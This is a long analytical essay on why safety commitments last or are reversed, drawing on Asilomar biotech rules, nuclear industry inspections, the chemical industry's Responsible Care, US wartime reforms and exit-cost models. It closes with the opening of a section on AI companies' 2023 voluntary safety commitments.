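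Some of the most worried scientists changed their minds. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had argued for a wider halt in 1974 and then spent much of the next two years breeding a weakened strain of K-12. In April 1977, he wrote to the director of NIH that he no longer thought inserting foreign DNA into such strains endangered anyone.

NIH first relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA research in December 1978, exempting some experiments and lowering the containment level for many others. In 1980 it moved most work with the E. coli strain K-12 to the lowest level. It loosened the rules again in 1982, but its advisory committee rejected a proposal to make them voluntary, and researchers still needed special approval to clone genes for the most poisonous toxins.

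### Who objected

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided the rules were unnecessary. Other biologists, including Erwin Chargaff and Robert Sinsheimer, thought them too lax from the beginning, because nobody could recall a new organism once it had escaped. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, suspended the riskier experiments there for several months.

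The objections to the later evidence were more specific. Some Falmouth participants complained that the published summary neglected the chance that K-12 would transfer its DNA to wild strains. Critics of the polyoma experiments, including the cancer researcher Barbara Rosenberg, thought NIH was concluding too much from one virus and downplaying the infections that did occur. NIH had also relaxed its rules before the polyoma results were published in March 1979.

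Many of the people who assessed the risk stood to gain from a low estimate. NIH both funded the research and oversaw it, and new companies hoped to sell its products. But people with less at stake reached similar conclusions. The specialists at Falmouth mostly studied infections rather than recombinant DNA. In Cambridge, a panel of eight residents, none of whom worked in the field, heard months of testimony and recommended letting the research resume with a few extra precautions.

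Of all the reversals so far, this one is the easiest to justify. The biologists had made their halt conditional on an assessment of the danger, and they carried out that assessment while the rules were in force. NIH then loosened the rules in steps, going furthest with K-12, the strain researchers understood best, and keeping the strictest controls on toxin genes. NIH would have had little reason to make these distinctions if biologists had just lost interest in the danger or if lobbying had decided the matter. The objectors were right that evidence about K-12 revealed little about other microbes, but that was a reason to test those microbes separately, not to keep the old rules for K-12.

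### Nuclear plant owners inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 caused no detectable deaths, but cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion. A presidential commission investigated, and the U.S. Congress held the first joint hearing of its main nuclear safety subcommittees on the findings. The commission wanted strict new federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own. In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

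*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known account, is named for the predicament of nuclear plant owners. An accident at the worst plant in the country could turn the public or the government against the best. Officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 because it wanted oil companies to create something similar. Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. About a third of them worked for INPO permanently, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying data from the site and another two weeks there,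 where they watched the operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO discouraged its inspectors from working through checklists because it did not want plants to aim at merely satisfying them.

INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites had a 1, while 10% to 15% had a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 would have led to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

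Grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Utilities insure their plants against damage through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which charged less for sites with better grades. No utility had tried leaving INPO. One that did would have had to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its insurance.

In the earlier model, each chemical firm could punish the other's cheating only if it found out, and only by dropping its own safeguards. INPO's inspections, by contrast, expose a careless plant before it has an accident, and only the plant's owner faces the embarrassment and higher insurance premiums.

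But peer pressure was not always enough. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began to report serious problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO responded with letters, meetings and more inspections, but the problems continued for over two years. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO managed to change the management only once the plant could not earn money without the regulator's consent, although the oil spill commission treats this as the moment when INPO proved its power.

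### How well the nuclear system has worked

In the three decades after Three Mile Island, American plants greatly reduced the number of automatic emergency shutdowns and, by the oil spill commission's figures, cut collective radiation accident rates to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Every utility joined, so there are no outsiders to compare members with. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and owners had a commercial reason to improve, since plants make more money when they run without interruption. Because INPO keeps its reports confidential, independent researchers cannot easily check whether plants with good grades were safer.

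The most serious known failure came in March 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin lining to contain the cooling water. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the owner delay shutting the plant down for an inspection. An NRC task force later concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had not adequately reviewed relevant experience, although spreading such experience was one of INPO's main jobs.

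The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) attributes severe problems at Davis-Besse and at the Millstone plant in Connecticut to managers who ignored or retaliated against workers who gave warnings. The group has also asked whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them. POGO, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not verified 389 important safety improvements that operators said they had made.

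INPO is still operating. It reported a budget of about $110 million and a staff of about 375 in its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), compared with $99 million and about 400 people in 2010. After inflation, the budget has shrunk by roughly a quarter, while the number of reactors has fallen by only about a tenth. Since 2021, INPO has concentrated on weaker plants. Large reviews now alternate with smaller visits, which may involve as few as four people at a strong plant. In other respects, the system has become stricter. NEIL once had to visit INPO's office to see the ratings but can now have copies of the full reports.

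Lighter inspection of good plants could be a sensible use of staff or the start of declining vigilance, and INPO's experience with generators shows how hard it is to tell which. After failures of plants' main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003, INPO started special visits to review the generators. Once performance improved, it suspended the visits and moved the staff to other problems. By 2016, faults in the generators' supporting systems had become more common, though ageing equipment may have caused some of them. INPO noticed the increase because it had kept collecting data after the visits stopped, and it began monitoring the faults again.

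### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Only people who lived close to a plant distinguished one company from another. Nash, who has studied such programmes, finds that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous.

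Responsible Care's American members had to adopt six codes containing over 100 practices, on subjects such as pollution and emergency planning. The codes required firms to have procedures and goals for reducing waste but did not specify how much to reduce it. Each firm assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a firm, but it expelled none for breaking the codes in the programme's first decade. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a study for an Australian research council, had already identified collective action problems in the programme.

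*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tests whether the programme worked, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories have had to file every year since 1987. The data cover 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, up to 1996. The programme grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these firms owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that norm. Suppose similar plants normally emit 100 units and one plant emits 130. If the norm falls to 80 the next year and the plant emits 120, its score gets worse even though it emits less than before.

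Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to belong to the programme. By this measure, members then improved more slowly than non-members, though they still became cleaner in absolute terms. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade, which Lenox later attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). But after 1990, members improved no faster than before the programme, while other firms improved faster than they had before.

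The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method relies on firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and few did. Members may also have appeared to improve more slowly because they reported their emissions more fully or had already made the easiest cuts. King and Lenox can say with more confidence that the programme did not make members improve faster than non-members.

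Routine emissions are also a poor measure of the danger that started the programme. Bhopal was an accident, and serious accidents are too rare to reveal much about individual firms. The programme may therefore have made another Bhopal less likely without affecting the emissions results. The oil spill commission took a more favourable view of Responsible Care and credited its success largely to executives who pressed laggards at industry meetings, but any effect of that pressure does not appear in the emissions data.

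King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can punish firms, and contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By the late 1990s, some industry leaders had publicly admitted that Responsible Care had disappointed them. In 2002, an official of the trade association told the Duke Chronicle that a management system had replaced the old codes and that members had to follow a new security programme with outside verification. The association later also required outside auditors to certify each member's management system. King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox played a direct role in the programme's reform.

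Certification meant members could no longer rely only on their own assessments. But an auditor can confirm that a firm has a procedure for setting pollution targets without showing that the targets are demanding. King and Lenox's data end years before certification was introduced, so they do not show whether it led members to pollute less.

### When firms follow through

Many firms besides chemical companies promise to police themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined a sample of American industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

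Surveillance helps while explicit threats do not, and one explanation is the manager's reason for making the promise. A manager who promises regular self-inspections because a regulator has threatened to fine her may have no reason to continue them once she no longer faces the fine. One who volunteers probably has another reason to carry them out, and frequent visits from the regulator remind her of it. Surveillance of competitors also reassures her that firms that skip inspections will not be able to undercut her. The result for threats may partly reflect which facilities regulators threaten, since they are likely to pick those they already distrust.

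This finding is in some tension with King's view, in the article for Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes use outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, to discipline their members. The two are easier to reconcile if the timing of the threat matters. A firm may make an empty promise when threatened, but it has a reason to keep its promise if it expects to be punished for breaking it. Either way, Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. The firms with the worst records are the least likely to improve on their own.

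### Fear of disaster or fear of regulation

The biologists who called for a halt in 1974 mainly feared the experiments. No agency was about to regulate them, and they drew attention to a hazard that few people outside their field had heard of. Fear of regulation came later, when Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. That fear gave laboratories a reason to obey the NIH guidelines, but it also gave scientists a reason to play down the risk. In March 1977, according to the history of science magazine Distillations, Berg said that the halt had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

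None of the bills became law, and the threat of legislation had largely passed by the time NIH relaxed its rules. The new evidence may therefore not fully explain why NIH acted when it did, but it explains much better which rules NIH relaxed and which it kept.

Nuclear utilities' fear of another accident was hard to separate from their fear of the government. Three Mile Island harmed its owner far more than its neighbours, and much of what other utilities feared from another accident was the government's reaction. The prospect of an accident gave utilities a reason to care about one another's plants, but at Peach Bottom the utility did not change until the regulator forced it to. Both fears remain, since the NRC can still close a plant, and the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 showed again how much damage a reactor can do. INPO's long life is therefore better evidence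 that self-regulation can last under steady pressure than that it can last without that pressure.

The chemical companies acted mainly to protect their reputation and keep regulators away. King and Lenox point out that pollution hurt these firms only by damaging the industry's reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing public opinion instead of emissions. A company that mainly feared Congress could get some of the protection it wanted just by joining the programme, while one that feared another Bhopal had reason to spend money wherever a leak was most likely.

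## What predicts survival or reversal

Inspections of nuclear plants, freedom for Austrian peasants and the NATO alliance differ in so many ways that almost anything could explain why they lasted. The reforms the United States adopted during the Second World War are easier to compare because they all come from one country within a few years. Three ended within about fifteen months of Japan's surrender in August 1945, and two are still in force.

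### Three reforms that ended

In 1941, the labour leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to bring 100,000 black Americans to Washington to protest against racial discrimination. According to BlackPast's *President's Committee on Fair Employment Practice (FEPC)*, a week before the planned march President Roosevelt signed an order creating a committee to investigate discrimination by defence contractors. The committee depended on Congress for its money. In 1945, President Truman asked Congress to make the policy permanent, but the House offered only half of the $500,000 he had requested for the committee. The news agency JTA reported that southern members added a clause reserving the money for closing the committee, while the committee's supporters added another that let it keep working until Congress created a permanent one. Congress never did, and the committee closed in June 1946. Job discrimination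 did not become illegal nationwide until the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

The federal government also paid for child care so that mothers could work in war industries. At the programme's peak in July 1944, about 130,000 children attended 3,102 centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Care* (2000). Congress had tied the money to wartime need, and in August 1945 the agency in charge announced that it would stop paying by the end of October. Protests from 26 states won the centres another four months of federal money. Just under 1,000 were still open in July 1946, mostly paid for with local money, but few of those lasted.

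Price controls were a much larger undertaking. At their height, by Time's count, they covered some 8 million items, and 235,000 volunteers on 5,561 local boards helped run them. The law behind them was due to expire on 30 June 1946. The day before, Truman vetoed an extension he thought too weak to work. In his *Veto of the Price Control Bill* (1946), he described the choice as one between "inflation with a statute and inflation without one". After four weeks without controls, he accepted a slightly stronger bill.

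On 9 November 1946, four days after the Republicans won control of Congress, Truman ended all wage controls and nearly all price controls. He explained in a statement (Truman Library, 1946) that many shortages had disappeared, sellers were holding back goods hoping for higher prices, and the public no longer supported the system. He kept rent control because housing was still very scarce. The election may not have mattered much. *Decontrol in U.S.A* (1946), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, suggested that Truman might have done the same if the Democrats had won, since the controls had been weakening since the end of the war or earlier.

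Price controls therefore ended partly because the problem they addressed was shrinking, and rent control survived where the problem persisted. The other two reforms ended although the need for them remained. Employers still discriminated, and the share of women in paid work fell briefly but began rising again in 1947. But the government no longer needed every available worker, and that need had given black Americans and working mothers much of their leverage.

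### Two that lasted

Before 1943, Americans paid their income tax in quarterly instalments. This worked while only the rich owed the tax, but the number of taxpayers grew sevenfold during the war, according to Tax Notes (2022). In June 1943, Congress required employers to withhold the tax from each paycheck, and they have done so ever since.

Congress had tried withholding twice before, during the Civil War and from 1913, and dropped it both times. The Washington Times (2013) attributes the second failure to employers' complaints about paperwork. By 1943, employers were already deducting Social Security contributions from wages, and the office that kept the records had shown it could handle hundreds of millions of wage reports. The same rule lasted once these systems were in place, which suggests that they made a large difference.

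Veterans' benefits lasted for other reasons. The original GI Bill of 1944 offered veterans education, loans and unemployment pay. Dortch (2017), in *GI Bills Enacted Prior to 2008 and Related Veterans' Educational Assistance Programs*, notes that 16.1 million Americans served in World War II, more than a third the number of working-age men, and that Congress feared mass unemployment when they came home. In 1932, the army had driven some 20,000 jobless World War I veterans out of Washington.

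The 1944 law did not cover later wars, so each new group of veterans needed a new law. The American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation, campaigned for two years for one to cover those who fought in Korea. *Our Korean War Story* (Stoffer 2022) describes the compromise that Congress passed in 1952, which kept the programme but made it less generous. The new unemployment benefit paid up to $26 a week for 26 weeks, or $676 in all, compared with up to $1,040 under the 1944 law.

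### War and racial equality

In July 1948, Truman ordered the armed forces to give equal treatment regardless of race, which led them to abolish separate black units over the next six years. The Soviet Union, by then a rival of the United States, had begun its blockade of West Berlin a month earlier and used American segregation effectively in its propaganda. Truman also needed black votes in that November's election, and Randolph was urging young black men to refuse the draft. The army moved slowly until the Korean War, when white units badly needed replacements and black soldiers were available.

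In their 1999 history *The Unsteady March*, Klinkner and Rogers Smith argue that racial reform in the United States has always happened this way. Progress has come only when a large war required black Americans' help, when the nature of the enemy led American leaders to justify the war in terms of equality, and when a protest movement pressed them to live up to those terms. The book finds these conditions in three periods: after the Revolution, after the Civil War, and from 1941 to 1968. Each burst of reform lasted ten to fifteen years, and 60 to 75 years of stagnation or retreat followed each of the first two.

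The fair employment committee fits this account well, since it closed after one enemy was gone and before the next had emerged. But three periods are too few to show which of the three conditions mattered, and Klinkner and Smith themselves call for more rigorous tests. History News Network's review, *Philip A. Klinkner and Rogers M. Smith, The Unsteady March*, objects that the theory leaves little room for political leaders or public opinion, and that the first two periods do not fit the claim that black Americans usually led the pressure for reform.

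Surveys from the 1940s also cast doubt on whether fighting Nazism changed white Americans' minds about race. *Civil Rights, World War II, and U.S. Public Opinion* (White 2016) found some decline in expressed prejudice but little new support for policies to reduce inequality. White Americans' opposition to a federal law against lynching seems to have grown during the war. After the war, white veterans were more likely than other white people to support such a law, but their views on segregation were no different. If public opinion barely moved, this may help explain why reformers relied on presidential orders and why Congress could close the committee so easily.

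The decades since the Cold War offer mixed evidence on whether commitments are reversed once a threat recedes. The Supreme Court disabled a central part of the Voting Rights Act in 2013, which fits a pattern of retreat. But 35 years after the Soviet collapse, the Civil Rights Act is still law and the armed forces have not returned to segregated units.

### Beneficiaries and investments

People who gain from a rule can defend it if they are organised and have votes. In the child care programme, the loudest protests came from California, where nearly a quarter of the children in the centres lived. California was also the only state that kept its programme going indefinitely. Veterans had a national organisation with members in every congressional district. The fair employment committee's supporters were well organised too, but few black southerners could vote, and southern members held great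 power in Congress.

Politicians sometimes plan for a programme's beneficiaries to defend it. Congress created Medicare, a health insurance programme for older people, in 1965. Patashnik and Zelizer describe President Lyndon Johnson's confidence that older people would mobilise to protect it, which they did.

Investments can protect a rule even if nobody likes it. Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), tracked six kinds of American reform after Congress passed them and concluded that the lasting ones broke up the old network of interests around each policy. Airline deregulation is the clearest example. After Congress freed fares and routes in 1978, airlines rebuilt their networks around large hubs, new competitors entered, and the agency that had set fares closed. Restoring the old system would have meant rebuilding the agency and disrupting the airlines. The tax reform of 1986, by contrast,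 removed many special exemptions but left the same committees and lobbyists in place, and Congress gradually added new exemptions.

Six cases cannot establish a general rule, and these reforms were not responses to a common danger. They are still useful here because, as Kelman (2008) points out in *How to sustain reforms*, they served the general public and had no powerful group behind them. Many safety rules are in the same position.

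Tax withholding shows how hard it is to prove that investments keep a rule in place. *What a History of Tax Withholding Tells Us* (Desai, 2014) considers whether the 1943 law has become entrenched, and quotes the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's test of whether a law survives when a majority opposes it. No majority has seriously tried to repeal wage withholding, so it has never faced that test. But in 1982 Congress also required banks to withhold tax on interest and dividends. Banks had not yet built their systems around the new rule, and they organised a huge letter-writing campaign by their customers. Congress repealed the rule within a year.

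### Legal form and monitoring

Among the American reforms, laws did not always outlast presidential orders. Price controls ended even though they were based on a law, while the military desegregation that began with an order lasted. Leeds and Savun likewise found that ratifying an alliance made no clear difference to whether states broke it.

A better predictor is what happens if nobody acts. The fair employment committee and the child care centres needed new money from Congress, and price controls needed a new law, so opponents only had to block or delay these measures. But employers must keep withholding tax unless Congress ends the requirement. Inaction likewise worked against Prussia's promised constitution and in favour of Austria's freed peasants.

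Even a rule that continues by default can stop working in practice, which is why monitoring matters. In industry, the nuclear operators' inspections contrast with the chemical companies' self-assessments. Eastern European governments adopted sweeping reforms to join the European Union, which could no longer threaten to keep them out once they were members. Galiani, Torre and Torrens (2015), in *International Organizations and Structural Reforms*, thought that the backsliding many people feared had not happened. But Székely and Ward-Warmedinger (2018), in *Reform Reversal in Former Transition Economies (FTEs) of the European Union*, described widespread reversals, including in Poland and Hungary, which had been among the most successful reformers.

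Where European law applied, it could often stop governments from repealing a reform or make them restore it. It was much less effective when the reform's text stayed the same but officials changed how an institution worked, which happened especially often in finance. Székely and Ward-Warmedinger attribute the reversals mainly to reforms outpacing social norms. The financial crisis is another likely cause, since many of the reversals happened during it. Both economists worked for the European Commission, which may have made them more inclined to blame national norms than the design of the Union's incentives.

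### New purposes, new governments and competitors

A commitment can survive the loss of its original purpose if people find another use for it, as NATO's members did in Bosnia. Congress first used veterans' benefits to prevent unemployment and later used them to attract recruits, which became more important after the draft ended in 1973. The wartime child care centres grew out of nursery schools that the government set up in the Depression, mainly to employ teachers. The war then ended unemployment, but administrators argued that the schools would free mothers for war work, and as many as 1,150 of the schools found new funding. In 1945 the centres could have served another purpose, since many mothers still needed to work, but most politicians did not accept this as a reason to spend public money.

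Changes of government matter because new leaders have less reason to protect their predecessors' work. In *Matters of Life and Death*, Berry, Burden and Howell followed American federal programmes from the early 1970s and found that Congress was more likely to end those created by a Congress with a different partisan make-up. The study covered 2,059 programmes, and terminations spiked during Ronald Reagan's first year as president, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

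A programme's age also predicts whether it survives. According to a Niskanen Center discussion of the same research, a new programme has a 4% to 5% chance each year of being restructured or ended during its first decade, including a 1% chance of being ended outright. Programmes that survive about ten years become considerably safer. This may be because they gain beneficiaries and investments over time, or because weak programmes end early and the survivors were stronger from the start. These figures cover all federal programmes, few of which began as responses to a shared threat.

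Competition can end a rule by making it more expensive to obey. After the bank failures of the Depression, Congress let regulators cap the interest that banks paid on savings, partly because it feared that banks competing for deposits would make riskier loans to cover the higher interest. In the late 1970s, inflation pushed market interest rates far above the cap. Money market funds, which were exempt, grew from about $4 billion in 1977 to more than $70 billion in 1980, largely by drawing deposits from banks. That year, Congress voted to phase out the cap. Inflation would have made the cap unpopular anyway, but savers could not have moved their money so easily if it had covered the funds too.

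### A price for leaving

Many of these predictors work by raising the exit cost. The model of the two chemical firms can include this as a single payment, *K*, that a firm makes in the year it breaks its promise. *K* might represent a fine, a cancelled insurance policy or equipment that becomes worthless. As before, *c* is the yearly cost of safeguards, *pL* is the expected loss that one careless firm adds for each of the two firms, and δ is the discount factor.

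Adding *K* to a cheating firm's costs in the first year changes the earlier condition for keeping the promise to

*c* ≤ *pL*(1 + δ) + *K*(1 − δ).

Suppose that safeguards cost 10 and the danger has fallen so far that *pL* is only 4. Without an exit cost, the firms would break their promise however patient they were. If δ is 0.9, the condition becomes 10 ≤ 7.6 + 0.1*K*, so *K* must be at least 24. This minimum equals the total a firm would save by cheating, which is 6 in the first year plus 2 in each later year, with the later savings worth 18 today.

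With an exit cost of 24 or more, each firm keeps paying 10 a year for safeguards to avoid an expected loss of 8. Neither firm would adopt the safeguards if it didn't already have them. An exit cost of 100 would preserve them even if the danger disappeared entirely.

A much smaller exit cost is enough when the safeguards are still worth having. If *pL* is 5.5, a manager with a δ of 0.75 would break the promise with no exit cost, but an exit cost of 1.5 would stop her. Modest exit costs can therefore keep short-sighted managers from breaking useful commitments without locking anyone into useless ones.

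Patience has the opposite effect once a rule costs more than it is worth. With *pL* at 4, a firm with a δ of 0.5 would need an exit cost of 8 to stay, while one with a δ of 0.95 would need 44. The patient firm cares more about the yearly savings from leaving, and it pays the exit cost *K* only once.

Galiani and colleagues reach a related result for economic reforms. In their model, supporters and opponents of a reform take turns in government, and reversing it harms both sides. Outside funding helps supporters pass more ambitious reforms, but it also makes reversal more likely, because more opponents lose out, unless reversal would do enough harm to deter it. They use Greece as an example of such deterrence. A party that opposed the terms of the country's bailout won the 2015 election, but leaving the euro would have been so disruptive that the government stayed in and accepted new terms.

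### The ratchet effect

The difficulty of ending some measures can explain why governments often shrink after a crisis but remain larger than they were before it, a pattern called the ratchet effect. A crisis leads a government to adopt many measures at once. When the danger passes, it drops those that are easy to end and keeps those that are hard to end, including some it would not have adopted in normal times.

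The economic historian Robert Higgs popularised the idea in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which traces the growth of American government through two world wars and the Depression. Higgs thought crises also changed beliefs. People who had lived under wartime controls became more willing to accept government intervention later, and courts that had approved emergency powers left precedents for using them again.

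Tests of the ratchet in public spending have given mixed results. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found a similar pattern in Britain, where the government spent about an eighth of national income before the First World War and about a quarter in the 1920s. But much of the increase went on war pensions and interest on war debt, which the government could hardly stop paying. Karen Rasler and William Thompson (1985) compared several major powers and found that global wars tended to raise spending permanently, while smaller wars usually had temporary effects.

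Whether American federal spending shows a ratchet depends on the dates compared. Spending was about 10% of national income in 1940, rose above 40% during World War II and was back to about 11% by 1948, so by that measure the war left almost no ratchet. Spending then reached about 20% in 1953, during the Korean War, and has rarely fallen far below that since. Much of this lasting increase came from spending on a new enemy and later on pensions and health care, though wartime taxes made it easier to pay for. Higgs would reply that spending is a poor measure of government power, since price controls or a military draft can change millions of lives while adding little to the budget.

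Critics of growing government usually describe the ratchet as a problem, and their objection applies to safety rules too, because whatever makes good rules hard to repeal also protects bad ones. Some New York City apartments are still under a form of rent control that descends from the wartime system. Their tenants value it, but many economists believe such controls discourage owners from maintaining buildings.

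Commitments with high exit costs can still fail, and the failure can be very expensive. In the 1990s, Argentina fixed its currency to the dollar by law. People relied on this and wrote loans and contracts in dollars, which made the policy very expensive to abandon. The government abandoned it anyway in early 2002, during a severe crisis, and the economy shrank by about a tenth that year. A lower exit cost might have let the government abandon the policy earlier and with less damage.

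### Clauses that let people leave

Sunset clauses and escape clauses are meant to keep a commitment from lasting too long, and they make it easier to abandon, but they could also help it last. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has given the best-known explanation of why states want them. A government that is unsure who will gain from an agreement may refuse to join one that lasts forever, but it may accept a limited term because it can renegotiate or leave once it has seen how the agreement works.

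Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries such as West Germany and Italy hesitated to give up nuclear weapons permanently when they did not know how the treaty would affect their security or their nuclear industries. The negotiators settled on a term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to continue. In 1995, the members extended the treaty indefinitely. A permanent treaty might have had fewer members in 1968 and less chance of surviving.

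Koremenos also studied a random sample of international agreements and found that they more often had limited terms and escape clauses when governments faced more uncertainty. This supports her account of why states choose these provisions, but it is weaker evidence that agreements with them last longer. New START and American price controls both had fixed terms. New START expired without a replacement, and opponents of price controls used the deadline to weaken the law.

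An escape clause can keep one bad year from ending a useful agreement. Suppose that *pL* is 8, δ is 0.9, and a shortage of parts raises the cost of one firm's safeguards from 10 to 80 for a single year. If the firm skips them, it saves a net 72. Its neighbour then drops its own safeguards for good, which costs the first firm 6 in each later year, a present value of 54. Because 72 is more than 54, the firm will break the promise, and both firms will lose the agreement.

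Now suppose an escape clause lets either firm skip a year if it pays its neighbour 8 for the added danger. The firm with the shortage saves 64 after paying, and the agreement resumes the next year. In an ordinary year, skipping would save only 2, so neither firm would use the clause. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made this argument about trade agreements in 2001 and stressed that an escape clause works only if using it costs something.

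An escape clause suits a temporary rise in costs much better than a lasting fall in perceived danger. Once a firm no longer fears an explosion, it has no reason to return to the commitment. A sunset clause may suit a fall in perceived danger better, because it forces people to review the evidence on a set date. But if they have merely stopped paying attention, the rule will expire whether or not the danger has passed. A review that leaves the rule in force unless people vote to end it would reduce that risk, but would let more outdated rules survive.

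### How the cases compare

The table scores thirteen commitments on the seven predictors. A plus means the predictor favoured survival, a minus means it favoured reversal, and a zero means its effect was small, mixed or unclear. "Default" is whether the commitment would continue in practice if nobody acted. A minus for government means less committed leaders took over, and a minus for competition means those who complied lost ground to those who did not.

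| Commitment | Organised beneficiaries | Investments | Default | Monitoring | New purpose | Government | Competition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair employment committee | 0 | − | − | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | Ended |
| Federal child care | 0 | − | − | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | Ended, except in a few places |
| Price controls | − | − | − | + | − | − | − | Ended, except on rents, sugar and rice |
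| Tax withholding | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | Lasted |
| Veterans' benefits | + | 0 | − | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | Lasted in altered form |
| Military desegregation | + | + | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | Lasted |
| Prussia's promised constitution | − | − | − | − | − | 0 | 0 | Broken |
| Freedom for Austrian peasants | + | + | + | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | Lasted |
| Wartime nuclear sharing with Britain | − | − | − | − | 0 | − | 0 | Ended, revived in 1958 |
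| NATO | + | + | + | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | Lasted |
| Recombinant DNA rules after Asilomar | 0 | 0 | + | + | − | 0 | − | Relaxed as evidence improved |
| Nuclear operators' inspections | + | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | + | Lasted |
| Responsible Care | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0 | 0 | − | Lasted, with little measurable effect |

Several cases do not fit the seven predictors well. Veterans' benefits needed a new law after each war but survived because a strong organisation kept demanding one. Price controls had thousands of local monitors and still collapsed. Biologists relaxed the recombinant DNA rules mainly because of what they had learned, which none of the predictors measures. Military desegregation scores well, but its early survival is weak evidence of what happens when a threat fades, because the Cold War lasted another four decades. Responsible Care shows that a programme can continue without doing much.

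These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and anyone scoring them already knows how they ended. That knowledge probably affects the investments column most. Every commitment with a plus in that column lasted, but a rule that lasts also has more time to attract investments. The three attempts at tax withholding are better evidence, because the payroll systems for Social Security were in place before Congress's third attempt.

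## AI developers' safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

AI companies made, rewrote and partly abandoned their main safety promises in less than three years, while the American chemical industry took more than a decade to replace the codes it adopted after Bhopal. Anthropic and OpenAI published successive versions of theirs, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

This period is a good test of what company promises depend on, because the danger they addressed did not recede. AI models were far more capable in 2026 than in 2023, and the companies described the risks as growing. When a company weakened a promise anyway, either it did not believe its own warnings or the promise had depended on something besides fear of AI.

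### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, AI developers promised to attack their own models in search of dangers (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run a model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

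The companies intended these commitments "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The promises therefore continue indefinitely unless legislators act, which is almost the opposite of a sunset clause. This arrangement suited companies that expected a law soon and wanted to influence it. But nobody specified whose regulations would count, or what would happen if legislators did nothing for years. The companies also set no penalty for breaking a promise and named nobody to check whether they kept their promises.

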